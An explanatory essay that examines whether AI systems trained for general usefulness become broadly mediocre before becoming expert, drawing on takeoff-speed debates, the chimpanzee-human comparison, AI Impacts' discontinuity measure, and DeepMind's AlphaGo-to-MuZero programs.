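# Does training AI for generality give broad, shallow ability before deep ability? Evidence from game-playing agents and language models

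## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Some artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters expect that systems selected directly for general usefulness will become weakly competent at very many tasks before they become expert at most of them. They also expect these abilities to then deepen smoothly, with no point at which general intelligence suddenly appears.

The forecast belongs to a long argument over how AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled definition that usually means a system able to do most of the intellectual work people can do. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI itself. Three other writers on controlling advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, expect a sharp jump in capabilities once AGI arrives,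 according to *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. That would leave developers a single attempt at giving such a system the right values. If weak general systems come first, developers can study their faults and try again.

### Order, smoothness and cause

The forecast contains three claims, and each can be true while another is false.

- **Order.** Breadth comes before depth: a system reaches modest competence on nearly all tasks well before it reaches expert level on most of them. This is the shallow-first claim.
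- **Smoothness.** Progress contains no jump worth many years of the earlier trend.
- **Cause.** Order and smoothness both follow from the target of training, general usefulness.

If a system went overnight from useless to mediocre at everything and then improved slowly for ten years, the order claim would hold but the smoothness claim would fail. If a developer instead added one expert skill a month for years, the average score would climb steadily, but the order claim would be false. The causal claim could fail even if the other two held. A model trained on a vast range of human writing might pick up a little of everything because the writing contains a little of everything, whatever its developers were aiming at.

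A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps...*, an online essay about human evolution, states the causal claim clearly. According to the commenter, what matters is "what the target of the optimization is", rather than the optimiser's skill. The commenter expects that developers who searched as blindly as natural selection would still make gradual progress, as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

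Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Pretraining is a long first stage in which a network learns to predict parts of a very large dataset, usually the next piece of a text. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained network further, on a smaller dataset or towards a narrower goal.

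"The target of training" can mean either the quantity that the algorithm improves, such as a game score or the accuracy of predicted text, or the standard by which developers decide which systems to keep and build upon. The two differ for a language model, since pretraining improves prediction while customers pay for help with their work. The comment about usefulness concerns the developers' standard, so evidence about the algorithm's target does not automatically apply to it.

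### Breadth and depth in numbers

Take a stated set of tasks and score a system on each from 0 to 1, where 1 is expert level. Depth is the score on a single task. Breadth at a level L is the share of tasks on which the system scores at least L:

B(L) = (number of tasks with a score of L or more) ÷ (number of tasks)

Here are two imaginary systems and five tasks.

| System | Scores on the five tasks | Average | Breadth at level 0.3 | Breadth at level 1 |
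|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 40% |

The systems have almost nothing in common, but their averages agree because the average score equals the area under the curve of B(L) from L = 0 to L = 1. System A's curve stays at 100% up to level 0.4 and then drops to zero, while System B's stays at 40% throughout. These curves have the same area but different shapes, and the order claim is about the shapes. An average over a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) therefore can't be used to distinguish a shallow generalist from an expert at two things.

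*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which requires both breadth and depth, but it reports the result as a single score between 0% and 100%. That score doesn't show whether breadth came before depth, so a reader has to look at the component scores.

The claim that shallow ability comes first is informative only if there is a period when breadth at the low level is nearly complete while breadth at the expert level is still small. Without this condition, the claim would be trivial, because any rising skill passes through a low level before a high one. Even a concert pianist was once mediocre, and breadth at level 0.3 can never be smaller than breadth at level 1. A developer who moves from system A to expert scores on every task has passed through a period of broad, shallow ability, but one who starts from system B and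 masters the remaining tasks one at a time has not, even though each new skill was mediocre before it was good.

Any cut-off for "nearly complete" is a choice. Breadth of 90% at the modest level and 20% at the expert level would be reasonable, but someone has to set the figures and the list of tasks before looking at the scores. The list matters at least as much as the figures, because a system will look broad on a list that contains only the tasks its developers trained it on.

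### Levels of AGI

The example took for granted a common scale, on which 0.4 at chess and 0.4 at translation mean the same thing. Researchers usually build such a scale by comparison with people. The best-known attempt comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that most readers know by the rest of its title, "Levels of AGI". They define performance as the depth of a system's abilities relative to humans, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. Crossing the two gives a grid. Apart from a bottom row for things that are not AI, such as calculators, it looks like this, with their own examples from 2023:

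| Performance | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
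| Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structure), AlphaZero (board games) | None yet |

Above the lowest level, the percentiles are measured against people who have the skill. For instance, a system's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

The right-hand column, where the general systems of 2023 appear only at the bottom, is weak support for the shallow-first claim. A general rating is the minimum performance over most tasks, so system A and a very uneven system could receive the same one. Morris and colleagues judged the language models of September 2023 to be competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks. They expected such unevenness to continue and allowed that progress between levels might be nonlinear, so in using the grid they do not claim that progress follows a set order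 or is smooth.

They also did not specify what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general, which is the number that matters most for the order claim. They thought it would be very high but probably below 100%. Later work has found other gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the link between human percentiles and levels still needs to be specified further, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing efforts to measure progress do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

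Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, make a more basic objection. They argue that generality comes in degrees, so a grid with one column for "narrow" and one for "general" has no room for anything in between. Lassiter and Bent (2026) read them the same way in their survey, *Defining AI Agents*. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose six levels: G.0 for no ability at all, G.1 for a single speciality, G.2 for a family of related tasks, G.3 for several different domains, G.4 for most human cognitive domains, and G.5 for all of them. They place AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5 at G.3. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) had already made a smaller change by adding a middle column headed "Broad".

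The objection is a fair criticism of the two columns, but less so of the definition behind them, because a range of tasks is already a matter of degree. The replacement's levels are described in terms of "mastery", which brings depth back into a scale meant to measure breadth. The scale has no obvious place for a system that is mediocre at everything, which is the case the shallow-first claim describes. It also doesn't register deepening. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later and stronger model with access to tools, receives the same G.3 as ChatGPT-3.5. Reporting the percentage of a stated list of tasks that a system can do at a low level, and separately the percentage it can do at a high level, avoids both problems.

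### Three things called "general"

Suppose a developer uses the same learning procedure to train fifty networks, each on a different game. The procedure is general, but each network plays only one of the fifty games, a breadth of 2%. If another developer trains one network, with one set of weights, on all fifty games, the network itself is general, at least over those games. It may still fail completely at a fifty-first game, and success on tasks it wasn't trained on is a further achievement.

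People call all of these "generality", which confuses how they read the evidence. AlphaZero learned several board games with one algorithm but a separate network for each game. Morris and colleagues classify it as a narrow system. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts reports a claim, which it had not investigated, that AlphaZero was a leap in playing a variety of games "using the same system". The system was the same across games only if "system" means the algorithm rather than the weights.

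The shallow-first claim is about a system that does many things, so the most direct evidence comes from single networks that perform many tasks. Reusable algorithms provide only indirect evidence. Success at unfamiliar tasks also matters because, as Morris and colleagues point out, nobody can optimise a system in advance for every possible use, so a generally useful system must be able to learn new skills.

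### Measuring a jump

For smoothness, the most developed measure is again from AI Impacts. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) expresses the size of a jump as the number of years by which an advance arrived ahead of the earlier trend:

Size of jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' worked example, progress had been running at two units a year, and the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new invention reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It looked at 38 technological trends and found at least one jump of 10 years or more in 20 of them. Because it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, it treats its figures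 as a loose upper bound on how common they are.

By this standard, the AI cases it examined were smooth. The rating of the best chess program on one long-running list shows no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. The list does show a visible step in 2007, equal to a little over five years' progress. AlexNet, the neural network that sharply cut errors in a 2012 image-recognition contest, also falls short of the ten-year mark. But a finding of "no discontinuity" is weaker than it sounds. The AlexNet comparison rests on two years of earlier competition data, and ten years is a long time in this field. An advance could arrive four years early, astonish everyone working on the problem, and still count as smooth.

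The verdict also depends on how one extends the old trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* generally takes an average rate, linear or exponential, from the earlier data. For the tonnage of British warships, this approach yields eleven moderate jumps, whereas a hyperbolic curve, which steepens as it goes, yields none above ten years. The measure detects jumps in level but misses changes in pace. Land-speed records contain no jump of more than ten years against a single straight trend, although the pace rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the first jet-propelled car. *continuous takeoff is a bad name* argues that people really disagree about whether future progress will resemble past progress, rather than about continuity. A perfectly continuous S-shaped curve can be very hard to extrapolate, while a regular staircase is easy.

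AI Impacts excludes cases in which a measure rises from zero for the first time, because there is no earlier rate of progress to divide by. But people who believe in thresholds expect exactly such cases, in which a system gains an ability that no earlier system had. AI Impacts replies that an important new ability should also affect some broader measure on which there was already progress, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right for economic effects, but it helps less with abilities like succeeding at unfamiliar video games, for which a suitable older measure may not exist.

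### What each view predicts

The shallow-first claim predicts a period in which a generalist is modestly good at almost everything and expert at very little. AI Impacts describes the kind of agent one would expect in this period as "humanlike but somewhat worse in their capabilities". A generalist that is expert at a third of its tasks and still hopeless at another third counts against the claim, even if it improved smoothly.

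The threshold view holds that general intelligence appears abruptly once certain components are present together. It predicts that breadth will stay low at every level of ability, especially on unfamiliar tasks, and then rise at the low and high levels at nearly the same time. Past cases can count against this view but can hardly refute it. Its defenders can always reply that the systems so far lacked one of the components, and even if the components improve smoothly, what a system can do could still change suddenly once the last one is in place.

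If ability develops unevenly, or is jagged, we should expect a profile like system B's across more tasks. The system would reach expert scores on some tasks early while scoring poorly on others that people find no harder, and the gap would persist as its average improved. That average could still rise smoothly, but particular skills could jump as machines take over whole jobs. In an example that AI Impacts discusses, a self-driving car must be adequate at every part of driving before anyone lets it on the road, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety might then improve abruptly when such cars became common. AI Impacts doubts that this happens often, because new technology usually helps people with part of a job before it does the whole job.

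None of these patterns would by itself establish the causal claim. Testing it requires systems that share a method but differ in their target, such as the same kind of network trained on one game and on fifty. Even this comparison can mislead. If both networks receive the same total amount of training, split equally among the games, the generalist gets a fiftieth as much practice at each one, which may explain its mediocre play.

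## Chimpanzees and humans: the argument from what evolution selected for

The oldest evidence in this debate is an uncontrolled comparison from biology. Humans and chimpanzees diverged from a common ancestor a few million years ago. Their brains are very similar, and the human brain is only three to four times as large. Yet only humans build nuclear power stations or any of the technology that leads to them. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that this gap points to a threshold in general intelligence. If a modest improvement to a chimpanzee-like brain brought an enormous gain in power, a modest improvement to an AI system might do the same.

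Yudkowsky explained the reasoning in September 2021, in a written commentary on *Takeoff speeds*. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. Our ancestors needed to chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit one another, and evolution never selected them for metallurgy or nuclear physics. Since their descendants can do both, a fairly small number of genetic changes must have made people capable in many new fields at once. He concluded that some designs for a mind generalise far more widely than similar designs, whatever evolution was selecting for when it found them. By his rough estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain technology but less than 10% of our effect on the world.

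The gap between humans and chimpanzees looks larger or smaller depending on which tasks are compared. On a list of technical and scientific tasks, chimpanzees score close to zero. In a 2020 synthesis of the debate, Sammy Martin pointed out that humans also beat chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but by a much smaller margin.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano accepts that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is real but disputes its cause. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes Christiano's reply at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's life depends very little on designing technology, doing science or adding to a culture. These skills must have mattered somewhat, or humans would never have evolved, but they mattered so little that evolution left easy improvements in them unmade. Once conditions changed and the skills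 became more useful, evolution started selecting for them and they improved quickly. In his view, this change in selection pressure produced what looks like a threshold in intelligence.

One might object that evolution always selects for fitness, and human intelligence has turned out to be extremely good for fitness. Christiano answers that evolution can't look ahead to the skills that will matter most to an animal's distant descendants. He adds that it acts on individuals, who gain almost nothing from passing on knowledge to the next generation, even if their group gains a great deal.

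Christiano generalizes from this that selection makes continuous progress on the measure it selects for, but that other measures can change very fast. The same is true of human technology, where features that nobody is working on change abruptly all the time. AI developers will select for usefulness, so it should climb steadily. He accepts that individual training runs often go from not improving a skill to improving it, but he doesn't expect the field as a whole to do so.

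Weak general ability should therefore appear earlier in AI than it did in biology, and should be useful when it appears. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2018), a career advice organisation, Christiano said that if developers optimise AI systems for reasoning, "it appears much, much earlier". He found it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would beat humans at both. A system at the chimpanzee stage of AI development would therefore be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

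In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman offered rough numbers for how weakly evolution selected for intelligence. He suggested that the correlation between IQ and success at work may be 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, around 0.4 for simpler jobs, and 0.2 for repetitive manual labour. He presumed that it falls further for animals that graze or have no hands, and tried a value of 0.1 for orcas and elephants. In a simple linear model, one standard deviation of extra intelligence would then benefit an orca a sixth as much as a scientist. The animal figure is a guess, and success at work isn't the same as leaving descendants, but the numbers illustrate how a species could be able to evolve useful mental abilities and yet be under little selection pressure to do so.

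Quintin Pope reached a similar conclusion in 2023 about a related argument, the "sharp left turn". Some writers expect training to produce something inside an AI system that gains abilities much faster than training can add them, just as evolution produced human minds that then outpaced evolution. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* answers that the human leap had causes specific to evolution.

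### How much the gap can prove

Christiano also put a limit on how far anyone should change their mind because of the gap. In his words, the prior probability of his explanation "upper bounds the possible update about the nature of intelligence". The bound is easy to derive. Let *s* be the probability that, if intelligence has no threshold, evolution neglected the relevant skills in the way he describes. Suppose too that such neglect would make a large gap almost certain. Then the probability of seeing the gap without a threshold is at least *s*, and so:

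P(gap | threshold) ÷ P(gap | no threshold) ≤ 1 ÷ *s*

Someone who starts 20% confident in a threshold has odds of 1 to 4. If they set *s* at 50%, the gap can at most double those odds, raising their confidence to 33%. If they set *s* at 5%, the odds can grow up to twentyfold, raising their confidence to 83%. So how strongly the comparison supports a threshold depends on how plausible Christiano's story was before anyone used it to explain the gap. Yudkowsky thinks theories introduced to explain away a few awkward facts often deserve a low prior.

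Yudkowsky's more serious complaint is that even if Christiano is right about evolution, he has only explained away a piece of evidence for jumps. Christiano still needs a reason to expect smooth progress, and he takes it from the normal pattern of technological development. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He asked which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of the ideas behind it and handled 10% as many transactions, and he doubted that one existed.

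The history of technology in general doesn't easily settle this. AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so its count of past jumps gives neither man a strong default expectation. Christiano does establish that a single leap on a measure nobody was selecting for is poor evidence about progress on a measure that thousands of people are selecting for.

Differences among humans are harder for Christiano to explain. A reader of *Takeoff speeds* pointed out that people of average intelligence have brains about the same size as the mathematician John von Neumann's but are much worse at making technology. Christiano replied that his explanation still applies, but with less force because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

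### Ngo's two questions and Shah's answer

Ngo tested the reply by splitting it into two questions. He asked whether there are simple changes that would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and whether humans will continually pursue every simple yet powerful change to their AI systems. He put the probability of "yes" at 50% for the first and 30% for the second, but warned that both questions were very difficult to make precise. He later explained that by a simple change he meant one that moderate selection for early forms of culture could bring about in perhaps 100,000 years.

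He credits chimpanzees with fairly good memory, abstraction and social skills. What they seriously lack are cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Ngo considered three possible reasons and estimated how likely each was to be the main one:

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's credence |
|---|---|
| Cultural skills aren't very useful until other mental skills are near the human level | 40% |
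| They would be useful, but evolution doesn't select for them directly | 45% |
| They are too complex for such animals to acquire | 15% |

Christiano's argument depends on the middle row being correct. That row has some support, because language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and a listener has to worry about being deceived. But Ngo noted that altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, probably by starting among relatives. If early culture would have been even more useful to chimpanzees, it is unclear why it did not emerge in the same way. The other two rows allow for sudden progress in AI, since new skills might become valuable, or easy to add, only after others are in place.

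A reader multiplied the two main credences and argued that, if Christiano's reply needs both answers to be "yes", it has a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance of succeeding, so Ngo should be 85% confident that it fails. Ngo disagreed. He had made only a small update towards very fast progress, because he thought an argument so many levels into the debate leaves out most of the relevant considerations. He also thought the two questions were closely linked, in which case multiplying the credences would be wrong.

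Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, rejected Ngo's framing of the problem. He wrote that the target of the optimisation matters and the optimiser's skill does not. He gave the example of a physicist who has spent years learning physics, and a good deal of mathematics along the way. When the physicist takes up abstract algebra to do new research in general relativity, they learn it much faster than a typical beginner would. A chart of their skill in algebra would be flat for years and then rise sharply, while a chart of their skill in physics would rise steadily throughout. Shah thought it would be strange to call the late start in algebra an oversight, since the physicist wasn't trying to learn algebra. Evolution wasn't selecting for culture either, and he preferred to drop words like "trying" and "dumb" and discuss only what each process selects for.

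The analogy is good, but part of it supports Ngo's view. The physicist learned algebra quickly because he or she already had the prerequisites. If an AI system already had most of what a new skill requires, developers could add that skill very quickly, even after years of steady effort to make the system useful. Shah replies that there would have been no jump if the physicist had studied algebra from the start.

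Shah and Ngo disagree mainly about what would happen if a breeder selected monkeys, generation after generation, for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects a much more continuous path than the one our ancestors took, at least if the breeder can reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leaned slightly towards a path about as abrupt as the real one. Shah's condition matters because steady selection can't do much to develop a skill that isn't rewarded until it is nearly complete.

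Ngo had further doubts about whether developers are in the breeder's position. Researchers can neglect a good idea for years, as they neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the idea may have a larger effect when researchers take it up than it would have had earlier. Late discoveries cause bigger jumps if insight and computing power are complements, so that more computing power makes each insight more valuable. If computing power can instead substitute for insight, its steady growth makes progress smoother. Ngo tentatively thought that the two had become more complementary in AI.

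He also worried that developers who want usefulness may be unable to specify it, so they may train a system on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that the resulting skills generalise, as happened with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The algorithm then isn't selecting for usefulness, just as evolution wasn't selecting for science. Christiano answered that such mismatches occur inside single projects but haven't affected the field as a whole, because researchers notice which systems are useful and build on those. That seems right when researchers can compare many systems over several years, but this kind of selection offers less protection against a surprise within a single large training run.

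### Copying skills from one person to the next

Ngo cited experiments by Lewis and Laland, researchers on cultural evolution, to support the possibility that culture becomes useful only once other skills are in place. By his account, the usefulness of culture rises exponentially with copying accuracy, and raising the chance of a correct copy from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of a chain of transmission.

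To see where the doubling comes from, suppose that each person who has a skill teaches one other, who copies it correctly with probability *p*. The chain ends at the first failure. Counting the inventor, the expected number of people who ever have the skill is:

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

| Chance of a correct copy | Expected number of people in the chain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
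| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain. Raising accuracy from 50% to 55% therefore adds only about 0.2 people to the chain, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds ten.

This favours a jump even if selection never changes its target. If a breeder raises copying accuracy by one percentage point a century, going from 80% to 90% takes ten centuries and lengthens the chain from five people to ten, or half a person per century. The next five points take five centuries and add ten people, which would have taken twenty centuries at the earlier rate. An archaeologist with finds from only those three dates would calculate a 1,500-year discontinuity using AI Impacts' formula. A complete record would show a curve that steepens without a break, though that might not reassure people living through the change.

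One reader replied that some skills are harder to copy than others; catching a fish, for example, is easier to imitate than building a house. As a species gets better at copying in general, fishing will be passed along long chains of imitation well before house-building is. Each skill may therefore take off abruptly while the number of lasting skills, which is what matters for power over the world, grows gradually.

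Ngo called this a good point and agreed that his argument wasn't conclusive. He added that accuracy probably matters more when skills build on one another. Suppose a technique rests on ten skills, each of which must be passed on correctly five times. The probability that all fifty copies are correct is about 0.5% at 90% accuracy and 7.7% at 95%, a fifteenfold difference. Breadth will therefore grow steadily if the skills are mostly independent and their difficulties are spread out, but if many have similar difficulty or share prerequisites, they may appear at nearly the same time.

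### A threshold on top of a smooth trend

Thane Ruthenis argues for a strong modern version of the threshold view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. On this view, adding skills to a system that lacks it doesn't make the system slightly general, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees is what we would expect when a species crosses the threshold.

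The argument is easiest to assess with a specific list of components. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives one in *Human Compatible*: human-level language comprehension, cumulative learning, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own mental activity. A system might score 0.9 on the first three and 0.1 on the last. If overall ability is the average of the four scores, the system gets 0.7 and is already quite capable. If ability is their product, it gets about 0.07, and raising the last score to 0.9 would make it nine times as able. Christiano expects overall ability to be closer to the average, while defenders of a threshold expect it to be closer to the product.

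Yudkowsky's favourite comparison is with a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every neutron leads on average to 0.999 others, almost none of an initial thousand will be left after ten thousand generations. At 1.001, there will be about 22 million. A tiny change in this number can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or runs away, and he made the same point about self-improving AI. He added that complicated systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth parts, so people who expect a single smooth curve may not know the details yet.

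But a binary property can depend on continuous trends, as criticality does. A pile's multiplication factor, *k*, rises gradually as its builders add material. Below the threshold, each neutron fed in from outside produces 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) neutrons in total, the same formula as for the chain of copied skills. A pile at 0.9 multiplies its input tenfold and a pile at 0.99 a hundredfold, so anyone measuring it can see criticality coming. A developer who tracked the right components of general intelligence might have the same kind of warning.

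Yudkowsky accepts that such precursors exist. He wrote that there was an almost critical nuclear pile about an hour before the first critical one. The smooth underlying trend guarantees intermediate systems, but it doesn't determine how long each will last or whether anyone will find it useful. The main dispute is therefore about the length of the interval, and neither the pile nor the chimpanzee comparison gives a figure for AI.

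Ngo used the closeness of the two species to argue in the other direction. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), he doubted that humans' underlying mental algorithms had changed much since the split from chimpanzees, because the brains are so alike and the time was so short. He attributed part of the human leap to a sharp cultural shift, which AI training won't repeat. A participant in the 2021 discussions noticed an awkward coincidence, that general reasoning and the capacity for culture seem to have appeared in humans at almost the same time. Individual scientists and inventors have also contributed far more than their share of progress. Both points suggest that culture may not be the whole explanation.

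### What Yudkowsky granted, and the missing step to breadth

In late 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky how strongly the shallow pattern-matching abilities of GPT-3, a model from 2020, supported Christiano's view. Yudkowsky answered that they were "some evidence" for the view of Dario Amodei, one of the researchers behind GPT-3. That view seemed to Yudkowsky close to Christiano's. He credited Amodei with something like a prediction in advance, but did not accept that a much larger version of the same design would match a human.

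His other remarks bear more directly on whether breadth comes before depth. In his commentary on Christiano, he wrote that humans had become general without anyone aiming for it, so the curve should look at least somewhat different when people do aim for it. His examples of systems built with that aim were GPT-3 and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which he said had "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought neither was as deeply general as a chimpanzee, but each beat chimpanzees across a wide range of tasks. MuZero is a weaker example than it sounds, because it used a separate network for each game. He told Ngo that GPT-3 had "a real breadth advantage" in some areas over a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence, but that this breadth amounted to little without that person's depth.

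He even found it "very plausibly true" that AI systems will be weaker than humans when they first become universal, meaning able in principle to take on any intellectual task. This is close to the shallow-first claim, though he is one of the firmest believers in a sudden jump. It didn't change his forecast, because he saw no reason why the weak stage should last for years. He also thought that a newly universal system might have some abilities far beyond anything a primate had at the same stage, such as writing code or doing exact arithmetic, which would make its profile uneven rather than shallow.

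Selecting for usefulness doesn't by itself favour a system that is mediocre at everything, since a company can also add expert skills one at a time, starting with the most profitable. Christiano therefore needs a further premise to get from usefulness to breadth. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that if universality is very helpful, designers will accept drawbacks such as higher cost or lower speed to get it as early as possible. His argument requires universality to be available in a weak and affordable form, which the threshold view denies. It also requires customers to pay more for modest ability at many tasks than for expert ability at one.

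One of the better arguments for smooth progress also gives a reason to doubt that this last condition will hold. Ngo pointed out that an animal has to be well-rounded to survive, but an AI system can be valuable without being good at every part of a job, because people can do the parts it does badly. Their help keeps a missing skill from holding back all the others, so the system's usefulness can rise gradually. It also lets a developer sell a system that is excellent at one part of a job and very bad at the rest, so the developer has less reason to make it passable at everything first.

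## AlphaGo to MuZero: one algorithm, a separate network for each game

Between 2016 and 2019, the AI company DeepMind presented four game-playing programs: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each relied on less human knowledge than the one before, and the last two learned several games by a single method. Strong specialist programs already existed for chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and comparing the last two programs with them shows how much depth, if any, DeepMind gave up to make its method more general.

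AlphaGo played only Go. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, by four games to one. Its ability at this single game surprised experts. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that Go programs had stayed at about strong amateur level for years, and that experts thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

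The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, improves on these first suggestions. Before every move in its training games, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations. Each starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a new position for the network to evaluate. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the rule for choosing which move to follow. Slightly simplified, the search picks the move with the highest value of:

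average result + 1.25 × *p* × √*N* ÷ (1 + *n*)

*p* is the network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and *N* is the total for all moves in that position. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. A move with a probability of 30% gets a bonus of 3.75 if none of them tried it and about 0.18 if 20 did. Since average results in this formula lie between 0 and 1, the search tries plausible moves early and then returns mainly to those that have done well.

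AlphaZero chooses its move according to how many simulations tried each one. After the game, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the following quantity, plus a small penalty on large weights:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

In the formula, *z* is the final result, *v* is the network's estimate of it, and π is the share of simulations that tried each move. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search uses 25%, 70% and 5% of its simulations on them. The second part of the formula is then about 1.09, and would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network also estimated the result at 0.2 and the player lost, the first part is 1.44. Over many games, the network learns to suggest immediately the moves that previously took hundreds of simulations to find, and the next search starts from better suggestions.

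AlphaZero starts with random weights, so it plays its first games at random. It then improves very quickly, mainly because it plays so much. In the 2017 experiments, it used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to play 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many.

### What DeepMind removed at each step

| Program | What DeepMind removed | What DeepMind still supplied |
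|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | (starting point) | Records of human games, features designed for Go, the rules |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games and most Go-specific features | The rules, the symmetry of the Go board, search settings tuned for Go |
| AlphaZero | Symmetry and tuning for Go | The rules |
| MuZero | The rules inside the search | Legal moves in the actual position, rewards and results |

Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the rules, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each training position into eight. This doesn't work in chess, because pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero doesn't do it, even in Go. AlphaZero also estimates an expected result rather than a probability of winning, since chess and shogi games can end in draws. DeepMind used nearly the same settings for all three games.

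AlphaZero's search uses a perfect simulator of the rules to find out what position a move leads to. MuZero replaces the simulator with a learned model, which turns the board into an internal state and predicts how each move would change that state. Training only requires the state to yield accurate predictions of rewards, good moves and final results, up to five steps ahead, so it doesn't have to resemble a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero learned without knowledge of the rules, but this is slightly too strong, because MuZero still receives a list of legal moves for the position on the real board.

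### Matches against the specialists

DeepMind tested AlphaZero twice against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion. In Go, AlphaZero played AlphaGo Zero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the second set of results in *Science* in December 2018, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

| Year and game | Conditions | AlphaZero's results |
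|---|---|---|
| 2017, chess | 100 games, one minute per move | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| 2017, shogi | 100 games, one minute per move | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| 2017, Go | 100 games, one minute per move | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| 2018, chess | 1,000 games, three hours each plus 15 seconds per move | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| 2018, shogi | Same time limits | Won 91.2% of games |
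| 2018, Go | Same time limits | Won 61% of games |

The first chess match, which Klein described in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, took place behind closed doors, and many chess players disputed its conditions. According to chess24, critics said DeepMind had handicapped Stockfish with too little memory for storing positions, an unusual number of processor cores, and a fixed minute per move that kept it from managing its own time. In response, DeepMind used the championship's hardware settings and a normal clock for the second match. AlphaZero won again, but its share of the points, counting a draw as half a point, fell from 64% to 57%.

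DeepMind also ran extra matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, a stored list of good early moves. AlphaZero won every match. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), the book finally let Stockfish win a substantial number of games when AlphaZero played black. Silver and colleagues blame some of AlphaZero's losses on the random opening moves they added to avoid repeating games.

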